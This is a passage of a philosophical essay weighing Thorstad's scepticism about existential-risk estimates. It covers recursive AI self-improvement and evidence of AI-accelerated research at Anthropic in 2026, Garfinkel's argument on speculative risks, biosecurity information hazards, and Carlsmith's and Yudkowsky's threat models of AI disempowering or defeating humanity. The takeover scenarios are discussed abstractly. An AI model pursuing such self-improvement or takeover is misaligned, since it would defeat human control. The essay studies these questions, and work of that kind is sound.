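Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and the thesis needs better support.

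Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Developers could simplify a computer emulation of a human brain once they had one, feed a system more data, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these developments plausible but sees no reason to think they would produce an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might become able to improve itself once its general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad replies that these two suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

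Thorstad is less successful with Bostrom's historical argument. Bostrom supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as fast as capacity rises. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, and he concludes that hardware's recalcitrance has been increasing. The effort per doubling has increased, but he defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, and later doublings add far more units than early ones. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts grew about 3-million-fold and effort grew 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

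Bostrom's assumption would have been roughly right if intelligence had grown in step with transistor counts. Thorstad's reply depends on his claim that intelligence grew far more slowly. The claim is very plausible, but it brings back the problem of units.

### AI-driven research in 2026

When Thorstad wrote the paper, AI systems did little AI research. According to an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude did not work without human involvement in any area measured. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that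 using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the field advances. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).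 Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably exaggerating, so the true figure is likely lower. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

On 5 November 2026, METR published stronger evidence of a speed-up, from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and none of it to faster growth in the computing power used for training.

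Staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than about five index points ahead, that doubling would exceed the 15 percent threshold. But Reuters notes in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) that METR considers these reports unreliable. People's gains on their own tasks are also usually larger than the gain in research as a whole.

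AI research can accelerate without the acceleration sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining process. For example, research might run 1.9 times as fast because AI had sped up half of the work 19-fold. The other half would still take as long as before, so research could never run more than twice as fast, and the gains would be nearly over. Research could also reach the same speed because AI had sped up all of the work a little, in which case much larger gains could follow.

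METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which favours the second explanation. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had earlier called a stall unlikely because its curves weren't flattening, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is weak evidence, since growth that later levels off also looks exponential at first, as the population example shows.

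Some causes of the recent speed-up can't continue for long. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't keep growing at that rate for long.

METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, in areas such as programming and mathematics where a system can easily check its answers. Progress there may or may not spill over into harder areas.

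Mowshowitz reads the METR report as showing progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which self-improving AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The evidence supports the early part of such a scenario, in which AI noticeably speeds up AI research, but is much less informative about the later part, in which research keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability.

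Thorstad may still be right that bottlenecks and a shortage of ideas will slow self-improvement, but his confidence that the hypothesis is false now looks excessive. Suppose a speed-up like the one METR found is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who gave the explosion a 1 percent chance should then raise it to about 3 percent, which is still low but no longer negligible, and someone who started at 20 percent should raise it to about 43 percent.

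### Existential risk without a runaway

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments depend on runaway self-improvement because it would let a single system overtake its rivals before anyone could react. Carlsmith's argument requires only that sufficiently capable systems exist by 2070, with ordinary powers such as hacking, money and social influence. Thorstad approves of dropping the runaway but thinks it leaves Carlsmith with more to prove. If AI improves gradually, other developers have time to compete and governments have time to respond. Systems with less extreme abilities might also cause financial disasters or misfire weapons without being able to end humanity. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

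He adds that a distant threat is less urgent, because safety work on today's systems might not apply to later ones and future generations will know more. The 2026 evidence considerably weakens this point. Even if self-improvement fades after doubling the pace of research, developers could make ten years' progress in five. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a faster pace leaves less time to put safeguards in place, so a speed-up well short of an explosion could still make Carlsmith's later premises more probable.

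## Estimates that rest on unspecified or unknown mechanisms

Scientists have described how a runaway greenhouse effect would happen, so Halstead could test the idea by comparing the carbon dioxide it would require with the fuel people could burn. Several of the estimates Thorstad criticises come without a causal account detailed enough for anyone to check a step. Thorstad sees no reason to assign much probability to a catastrophe with so little evidence for it.

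A route can be missing for different reasons, and these affect what a reader can fairly ask for.

| State of the route | Example | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows it | Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity | How often new technology has brought dangerous surprises |
| Someone claims to know it but withholds it | Private accounts of how an engineered pandemic could end humanity | The verdict of a trusted reviewer who has seen the account |
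| Someone has published an outline | Carlsmith's steps from deployment to disempowerment | The probability of each step |
| A smarter agent would devise it | A superhuman AI's plan to defeat humanity | The AI's abilities, goals and starting position |

Readers can ask why Ord put the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 and not 1 in 3,000, though it would be unreasonable to ask him how such a danger would kill people. An outline of how a catastrophe would happen gives critics more to dispute. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, disputed his premises one by one. Engineered pandemics belong in two rows of the table because Ord published an outline, while other effective altruists say they know more than they can safely reveal.

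### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad coined the phrase "regression to the inscrutable" for a tendency among effective altruists to grow more confident in the risks that are hardest to study. Ord's ranking fits the description, with AI first, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks tied for second, and nuclear war and climate change far below. Ord calls the argument about AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

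On the podcast, Thorstad said that none of the threats researchers have examined, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, now looks likely to end humanity. He said effective altruists then tell him that the real danger lies in future biotechnology or AI, about which there is much less evidence. He compares this to the boy who cried wolf, arguing that once the more plausible threats turned out to be unlikely to end humanity, people should have lowered their probabilities for the others too.

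Leah Pierson, one of the hosts, suggested that the pattern might be reasonable. If researchers can show that asteroids and climate change pose little risk, most of the remaining worry should be about threats that nobody can show to be small. Thorstad agreed that if the total risk this century is high, it must come from sources that are hard to evaluate, but he denied that there is any independent reason to think it is high.

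Her co-host, Sophie Gibert, compared the problem to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but expects the book to contain a mistake. Suppose the book has 50 sentences and the author has confirmed 49 of them. If the author knows the book contains a false sentence, it must be the last one. Without that knowledge, the 49 correct sentences are a reason to trust the last one too. Thorstad thinks existential risk is like the second case, in which no mistake is known.

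He is right about the total. Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a probability of 10 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If research reduces four of them to almost nothing, the total should fall to about 10 percent, and raising the fifth to keep the total at 41 percent would be a mistake. But the fifth risk now makes up nearly the whole total, although its own probability hasn't changed. A risk's share of the total can therefore grow without any bad reasoning, and Ord's ranking doesn't show that he raised his estimate for AI because other risks turned out to be small.

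Whether the estimate for the fifth risk should fall below 10 percent depends on what the alarms have in common. Suppose it is equally likely that one in five such alarms is sound and that none is. Each alarm then starts with a 10 percent chance of being sound. After four false alarms, the chance for the next one falls to about 6 percent, and it would take about 24 false alarms to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. Asteroids and supervolcanoes shouldn't count towards the 24, because humanity's long survival already showed that natural risks were low. Climate change should count only a little, since the reasons people could survive a hotter planet have nothing to do with AI. Thorstad's argument therefore supports some reduction, but not one of several orders of magnitude.

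Nanotechnology is a better example for Thorstad, because Yudkowsky raised the alarm about both nanotechnology and AI. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone and believed that only superintelligent AI could prevent it. He founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build that AI, and later warned that building it would kill everyone. This history is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's predictions of doom less, but it has less bearing on Carlsmith, who reaches a much lower probability by a different argument.

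### Garfinkel's argument

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, had already described the pattern and explained how it could arise without anyone making a mistake. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone hears about a possible threat and gives a 10 percent credence to the claim that it will lead to existential disaster by default.
2. If they could see the matter clearly, they would learn whether the claim is true. There is a 90 percent chance that they would stop worrying and a 10 percent chance that they would become almost certain of disaster.
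3. Some threats are much easier to see clearly than others. Climate researchers have tested models, historical data and well-defined concepts such as temperature. People who study misaligned AI rely on rough analogies, on today's systems and on ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence".
4. The most likely result is that worry about the easier threat falls to almost nothing while worry about the harder one stays at 10 percent.

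People should not lower their estimates for AI now just because clarity usually lowers an estimate, since there is a 10 percent chance that clarity would make them far more worried. Their average credence after learning the truth is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10 percent, which is already their estimate.

Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* the general rule that today's credence must equal the average of the credences someone expects to hold later, but can be higher or lower than most of them. He imagines a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president in 2022. The next piece of news would probably favour Macron and raise the estimate to 63 percent, but it might lower it to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60. So the forecaster can predict which way the estimate will probably move and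 still have no reason to change it now.

Garfinkel gave one reader the example of two slot machines, each with a 90 percent chance of being a type that never pays. The first has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings. A player who learns that the first machine never pays should prefer the second, even though they have learned nothing about it.

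Another reader thought 10 percent was too high a starting credence. This reader expected to lower about 99 percent of such threats to a credence of 1 percent and become certain of the rest, which implies starting at about 2 percent. Garfinkel replied that he meant only a handful of the most plausible threats, perhaps nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. For something like the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1 percent. He added that the 10 percent was his credence that a threat is a major risk. If a major risk means a 50 percent chance of disaster, his credence in disaster is only about 5 percent.

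His argument would work equally well with a starting credence of 2 percent or 1 in 10,000. It explains why AI might rank above climate change but doesn't support any particular estimate of AI risk. Garfinkel likewise observes that the starting credence matters a great deal for risks that are hard to analyse. He says he starts low himself, and the probabilities he assigns to Carlsmith's six premises combine to give an estimate of only 0.4 percent.

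### Selection effects

Garfinkel assumes that the starting credences are sensible. If they aren't, several kinds of selection could produce the same ranking with estimates that are too high.

Picking out the highest estimates can exaggerate risk. Suppose researchers examine 100 threats, each with a true risk of 1 in 10,000. They study 50 of them well and get within a factor of 3, but their estimates for the other 50 can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The highest estimates, up to 1 in 100, will nearly all be for the poorly understood threats, and these will attract attention. In this case people should lower the top estimates even before they learn more, because choosing the highest numbers favours errors on the high side. Lewis's rule doesn't protect them, since it applies to credences that already allow for such errors.

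The people who make the estimates may also be unrepresentative. People are more likely to spend a career on a speculative threat if they find it convincing, and those who find it silly rarely publish an estimate.

Thorstad also points to averaging, since a single very high estimate can dominate a mean. When Pierson asked him whether everyone who predicts a high risk is wrong, including superforecasters at about 1 in 100 and experts at 1 in 20, he answered "more or less". But averaging can't explain the forecasting tournament's medians, which one extreme answer would hardly move. His other point, that skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to forecasting the end of humanity, applies to medians too.

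A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* proposed a selection effect that involves no error. Society stops clearly dangerous activities, so the ones that continue are those whose danger is uncertain.

In principle, the record of past alarms could show whether the starting credences were too high. If a starting credence of 10 percent is right, the chance that all clarified threats turn out to be harmless is 59 percent for five threats but only 4 percent for thirty. Garfinkel accepts that his explanation works only if the list of plausible threats is short. He names six, and researchers have not settled all of them, so the record does not yet show whether his explanation is right or the starting credences were inflated.

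### Threats that nobody will describe

When Thorstad pressed effective altruists for a detailed account of how a pandemic could end humanity, they told him the details were an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. He asked a senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. In Part 9 of his series, he adds that one of the people he approached understood why he could not believe them without an argument.

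There is a serious case for withholding details about biological risks. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. They also point out that secrecy is fragile, because even if twenty-four people each discover something dangerous and say nothing, a twenty-fifth can make it public permanently.

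Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the harm of publication with a weapon design that accounts for 5 percent of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody publishes it, others will rediscover it in 10 years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today adds 10 more years, raising the risk from this design by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is correct only if the design has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it makes up 5 percent of the total risk, as they first say, the total rises by a fortieth, for example from 2 percent to 2.05 percent. This increase is still large if millions of lives are at stake, but it is much smaller than the one they state.

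They also doubt that disclosure would help much, because cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines work against many threats at once. This is a good answer for someone who already works in biosecurity, but a donor choosing between pandemics and malaria needs to know how large the risk is. Large purchases raise the same problem. Powered respirators for 80 million people, or 1 percent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and a government would want to know why ordinary masks were not enough.

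Some effective altruists object to the secrecy too. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that people outside the field can't tell whether the main threat comes from states, laboratory accidents or something else, and that crying "Info hazard!" "shuts down discussion by fiat". Newcomers then have to defer to senior people whose reasons they can't examine. The experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagreed about how to balance openness against the risk of misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that even published studies of the danger from AI were limited in transparency and method.

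An outsider can learn little from a refusal to share details. Someone with a sound account of the threat would probably call it an information hazard, but so would someone with a mistaken one. If people with sound accounts would do so 90 percent of the time and people with mistaken ones 60 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who began at 1 in 1,000 should then move to about 1 in 670, which is far below 1 in 30. Thorstad can therefore reasonably remain unconvinced, but he goes too far when he says that these worries don't have much evidence behind them, because he doesn't know what evidence people are withholding.

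Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that it is sometimes right to disclose a threat to a few people who could develop defences, and Thorstad suggested the CIA in the same spirit. But Bakerlee and Alexanian also worry that state weapons and biodefence programmes might build what they hear about, so a government agency is not an entirely safe audience. An independent, sceptical specialist sworn to secrecy might be safer. If the account convinced such a reviewer, outsiders would have much better evidence than a refusal to disclose provides, without learning anything dangerous.

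Bakerlee and Alexanian also think it fairly safe to discuss an imaginary virus with extreme properties, as long as nobody speculates about its biology. People can then debate in public whether releasing such a virus would end humanity, but not whether anyone could make it.

### Losing to a chess master

When asked how AI would defeat humanity, people who expect it to do so often reply that an amateur can be almost certain of losing to a chess master without being able to name the winning moves. An amateur who could predict those moves would play as well as the master. By this argument, nobody could describe the plan of an AI much smarter than any human, so being unable to describe it doesn't count against the prediction. In a Time magazine article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" if people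 built such an AI under anything like present conditions.

The amateur's prediction is reasonable because the amateur knows that the master wants to win, that both players start with the same pieces, and that in earlier games the stronger player has nearly always won when the gap in skill was large. Without this knowledge, the prediction would be much less certain. A master who starts without a queen may lose to a competent amateur, and no master can reliably beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always leads to a draw.

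We have less of this background for AI. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about whether an AI's goals would set it against us at all. People would start with control of almost all the world's factories, weapons and power stations, unless they had already handed much of that control to AI systems. Nobody knows how far intelligence alone would decide a contest where gathering information takes time and luck plays a part, and there are no earlier contests of this kind to learn from.

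The analogy shows that one can predict a defeat without describing how it will happen, so demanding the exact plan is unfair. But the prediction still requires evidence about the AI's goals, its advantage and its starting position. Researchers can study all of these to some extent without guessing what the AI would do.

### Does ignorance of the route suggest safety?

Not knowing how a catastrophe would happen doesn't show that it won't. The discussion beneath an earlier version of Garfinkel's post, which he published on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, includes an argument that most of the risk may lie in the chance that a reassuring analysis is wrong. In symbols,

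P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the analysis. Take Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction from climate change. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that his analysis has a serious flaw, and that the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000, or eleven times his figure. To reach Ord's 1 in 1,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be about 1 in 100. Someone would need to defend that number, and pointing out that analyses can be wrong is not enough. For AI and unforeseen risks the argument has even less to work with, because there is no detailed analysis showing a tiny risk in the first place.

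Failing to find a route to catastrophe can be evidence of safety if a careful search would probably have found one. If a search would uncover a real route half the time, finding nothing halves the odds that one exists. Halstead's review of the known climate mechanisms was a search of this kind. For engineered pandemics, sceptics can't search properly while other people withhold what they claim to know. A human search for a plan that only a superhuman AI could devise would fail whether or not the plan existed, so its failure is almost no evidence of safety. Nobody can search for dangers from unimagined technologies.

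### Surprises from new technology

History offers some support for Ord's category of unforeseen risks. The blog post *Don't Worry* discusses an article that reassured readers about self-sustaining nuclear fission two years before the Manhattan Project began to develop the atomic bomb. The reassurance was probably honest and reflected what physicists knew at the time. But the Manhattan Project also produced a false alarm, when physicists considered whether a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a report on the question, and no nuclear explosion has ignited the atmosphere.

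Pierson also gave effective altruists credit for worrying about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people did. Thorstad replied that one should judge them by what they actually predicted, which was pandemics and AI that could end humanity. By that standard, COVID-19 confirms only the milder claim that pandemics are dangerous, which he accepts. The nuclear example has the same limitation, because new technologies have often created serious dangers that people didn't expect, but none has yet ended humanity. However, if one had, nobody would have survived to observe it.

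These surprises are a good reason not to put the risk from unforeseen technology at zero, but they don't justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war, the most frightening surprise of the last century, at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. About 33 new dangers of that size would have to emerge in the next century to reach 1 in 30. A one in three chance of a single danger as great as the one Ord sees in AI would also be enough, but then his estimate for unforeseen risks would depend on his estimate for AI, which is equally disputed.

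## Can a subjective probability of catastrophe be defended?

Nobody can check Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics against a count of past catastrophes. But people who have to decide how much to spend on preventing such a catastrophe need to know more than that it is possible, even if saying only that might seem more honest.

### Why state a number?

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would cut the risk of human extinction from engineered pandemics by a tenth. At $5,000 a life, the same money could save 200,000 people from other causes of death. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even if we ignore future generations, the programme saves more lives in expectation as long as the risk is above 1 in 4,000. An official who turns it down because the money would save more lives elsewhere is treating the risk as below 1 in 4,000, even if she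 has never named a probability. Knowing only that extinction is possible doesn't help her decide, because an event is possible whether its chance is 1 in 30 or 1 in 30 million.

A number also gives critics something to dispute. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for climate change conflicts with Ord's 1 in 1,000, but it wouldn't conflict with a warning that climate change might conceivably end humanity. Much of Thorstad's case was possible only because longtermists were willing to state their credences.

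Ord explains in *The Precipice* that his estimates draw on knowledge and judgement beyond the arguments he had room to include, and that they are meant to give the right order of magnitude. They also allow for the efforts people will make to reduce the risks. Ord doesn't claim to have written down the step that leads to 1 in 30, which partly answers Thorstad's complaint that he can't find it. But readers then have to trust Ord's judgement, and critics can't correct reasoning that he hasn't published.

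According to *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, very few effective altruists explicitly calculate the expected value of their careers, donations or grants, but a background sense of the probabilities clearly informs their decisions. A figure that Ord offered as a best guess can therefore affect where money goes without anyone asking how much it would matter if he were wrong.

### Uncertainty is not safety

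A very low probability needs reasons too, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that people should go ahead with it anyway. Alexander says this commits the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, not knowing what it would do would be no reason to relax.

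Cowen might answer that inventions have a good safety record. Alexander supposes that there have been 100 major inventions since agriculture and that none has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate of about 0 percent. But he can also count about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor and, as he tells it, wiped it out, which suggests about 100 percent. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one success and one failure to the record, changes these estimates to about 1 percent and 93 percent. The second comparison is weaker than Alexander allows, since some of those ancestors may have evolved into their successors instead of being killed by them. Still, he is right that choosing between the comparisons requires an argument.

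Cowen also wrote that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. Alexander takes him to mean that if there are 100 possible outcomes, each has a 1 percent chance. He objects that people can list as many outcomes as they like. For example, the aliens might want to study us, or they might want to give us gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years, but these outcomes aren't equally specific or likely.

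Alexander makes a similar mistake himself when he says that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50 percent. Someone with no idea whether AI will kill humanity, enslave it or leave it alone can't give each outcome 50 percent. Alexander wants a number from Cowen, and gives his own credence in human extinction from AI as 33 percent. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't argue for the figure in the post.

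### What a one percent doubt can do

Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) poses a harder problem for sceptics. Ord and colleagues pointed out in a 2010 paper that a reassuring analysis may be wrong. Chappell extends this point, arguing that even 99 percent confidence in a reassuring model isn't enough to show that little is at stake. If another credible model implies enormous stakes and deserves 1 percent credence, it can outweigh everything else.

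The same reasoning applies to the size of a risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million under one model and 10 percent under another. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by how much credence each model deserves.

| Credence in the 10% model | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 910,000 |

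With 1 percent credence in the alarming model, the overall risk is about 0.1 percent, a thousand times what the favoured model implies. Lowering the favoured model's estimate from 1 in a million to zero would barely change that total. But if the alarming model deserves a credence of only 1 in a million, the overall risk is just 1.1 in a million. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the 1 percent credence can be justified.

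As with Halstead's climate figure, a general chance of error isn't enough. Perhaps 1 percent of careful risk analyses contain a serious mistake, but a mistake in the reassuring model wouldn't show that the alarming one was right. If the alarming model had only a 1 percent chance of being right when the reassuring one was mistaken, its overall probability would be 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be about 1 in 91,000.

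Humility also has much less effect on high estimates than on low ones. Someone who is sure of the 10 percent model and then gives the reassuring one equal credence only lowers their estimate to 5 percent. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't a bias, but vague doubts on both sides will tend to leave the overall estimate high.

Chappell applies his argument to the value of the future, where one model's positive estimate can cancel out another's negative one. A commenter, TFD, pointed out that a bell curve centred on zero includes huge positive values but still averages zero. Chappell accepts that other outcomes could outweigh a high stake, and had said from the start that his argument fails if an equally credible model implies equally high stakes in the opposite direction. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't cancel out this way, because a probability can't be negative. His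 argument is therefore safer when applied to the size of a risk than to the value of preventing it.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad replied to Chappell in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. Chappell had used the example of the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the near future. Thorstad had called the arguments for it inconclusive, and Chappell replied that it could justify longtermism without being probable. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a longtermist gives a disputed claim a small but significant probability, such as 1 percent, without much new evidence, and points out that this is enough to make the expected stakes very high.

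Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can name more claims of this kind. He invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would readily give it a probability below 10^-100. The way to answer such a claim is to argue that it is implausible, not to invent a rival future, and Thorstad thinks the time of perils needs the same kind of argument.

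Chappell answered that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. The commenter David Mathers argued in support that the carols are far more specific, while existential risk could fall in many different ways. He added that people generally don't want humanity to die out and may work towards safety for as long as they exist, whereas hardly anyone will want endless carols. This last reason is the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for. It doesn't show that people will succeed, but it makes a lasting fall in risk more likely than an arbitrary story about the future.

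Thorstad also argues that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another. That is true, since at most 100 incompatible claims can have a probability of 1 percent each. But Alexander's objection to counting outcomes applies here too. A broad claim, such as the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, can be probable even if each of the many possible futures it covers is not.

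The versions of the time of perils that support the highest values are more demanding. According to Thorstad, they combine four claims: risk is now 10 to 20 percent a century, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and the drop will last for a million years or more. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1 percent, or even 10^-15. If each claim has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000. For 10^-15, the chances would have to average about 1 in 5,600, which also needs a defence. Mathers said he would probably side with Chappell against a credence below about 1 in 10,000, though he finds such questions extremely hard to assess.

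Toby Crisford had raised a related problem in a comment on Chappell's post. A credence of 10^-20 in the time of perils sounds wildly overconfident, but someone who gives it 10 percent has to think humanity may be almost perfectly safe in the 50th century, which sounds overconfident too. He withdrew the objection when he realized that the risk could fall more slowly. If the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third, and so on, the chance of lasting N centuries is 1/N. Humanity's expected lifespan is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... centuries, a sum that grows without limit.

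But the sum grows so slowly that Crisford may have conceded too much. The first million centuries add only about 14 centuries to the expected lifespan, and the first trillion only about 28. If the population stays constant, an astronomical value has to come from tiny chances of extremely long futures. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* similarly finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

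Thorstad's last objection is that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value of reducing extinction risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, and calculates that cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives in expectation. If the argument also depended on a dozen further claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true given the others, the figure would fall to 10,000 lives. Thorstad notes that longtermists also use the gambit for disputed moral theories and for theories about how to make decisions, so the discounts accumulate.

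Further uncertain claims matter especially to people who ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested ignoring those around 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton those below 5 in 10^16. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is above both thresholds. Starting from 1 in 100,000, the probability falls below Borel's threshold if the benefit depends on one more claim with a 1 percent chance of being true, and below Monton's if it depends on six.

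Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, with illustrative numbers for readers who share his priors, and wasn't arguing for any particular probability. He also accused Thorstad of choosing the most likely model and ignoring the rest, citing an abstract in which Thorstad moves from "the time of perils hypothesis is probably false" to doubts about the importance of reducing existential risk. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know how uncertainty works and don't need reminding.

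Thorstad and Chappell each have a fair complaint about the other. Thorstad's wording covers both a hypothesis with a 10 percent chance and one with a chance of 10^-10, since both are probably false, but they have very different implications for longtermism. Chappell says he did not intend to persuade people who think the probability is negligible, and his arithmetic gives them no reason to change their minds. He grants in a footnote that people may give a claim a vanishingly small credence when they think it warranted, and he does this himself with "Pascalian muggers", strangers who promise an astronomical reward in return for your wallet.

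### Which claims are extraordinary?

Thorstad complains in another post in the series that effective altruists make extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. The slogan behind his complaint is correct, because by Bayes' rule a claim that starts with a lower probability needs stronger evidence to become credible. But we can't tell from the slogan which claims should start with a low probability.

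Chappell sees extreme assumptions in Thorstad's own work. He says Thorstad seems to assume that people can't settle other star systems within the next 2,000 years, and that Thorstad dismisses the idea that superintelligent AI might make the world much safer as "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Chappell can't imagine being so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now.

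Philosophers at GPI also disagreed about where an estimate should start. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that our time is very unlikely to be especially influential. If he is right, anyone who claims that this century will decide humanity's fate bears a heavy burden of proof. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticizes both of his arguments.

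A low prior of this kind can even make extinction look more likely. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines an argument that starts from how unlikely we are to be among the most important people who will ever live. The chance that our generation is the most important might be 1 in 100 if humanity lasts for 100 generations, but 1 in 100 million if it lasts for 100 million. Evidence that our time is crucial would therefore be a million times less surprising if humanity ends soon. Mogensen thinks we can resist this conclusion, but a sceptic who relies on the low prior has to explain how.

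*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes an exchange in which one writer couldn't see why anyone would be more than 90 percent sure that AI will develop at a pace people can survive. A sceptic replied that the writer had rejected historical rates as arbitrary but offered only uncertainty instead. That is a good reply to someone who wants the sceptic to change his mind, but it doesn't make historical rates the right guide to a technology without a close precedent.

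No rule settles who chooses the reference class. If, as Chappell maintains, neither side's starting point is the default, then Ord must argue his case to a reader who starts at 1 in a million, and Thorstad must argue his to a donor who starts at 1 in 30. Ord and Thorstad may then fail to persuade each other even if both are reasonable.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

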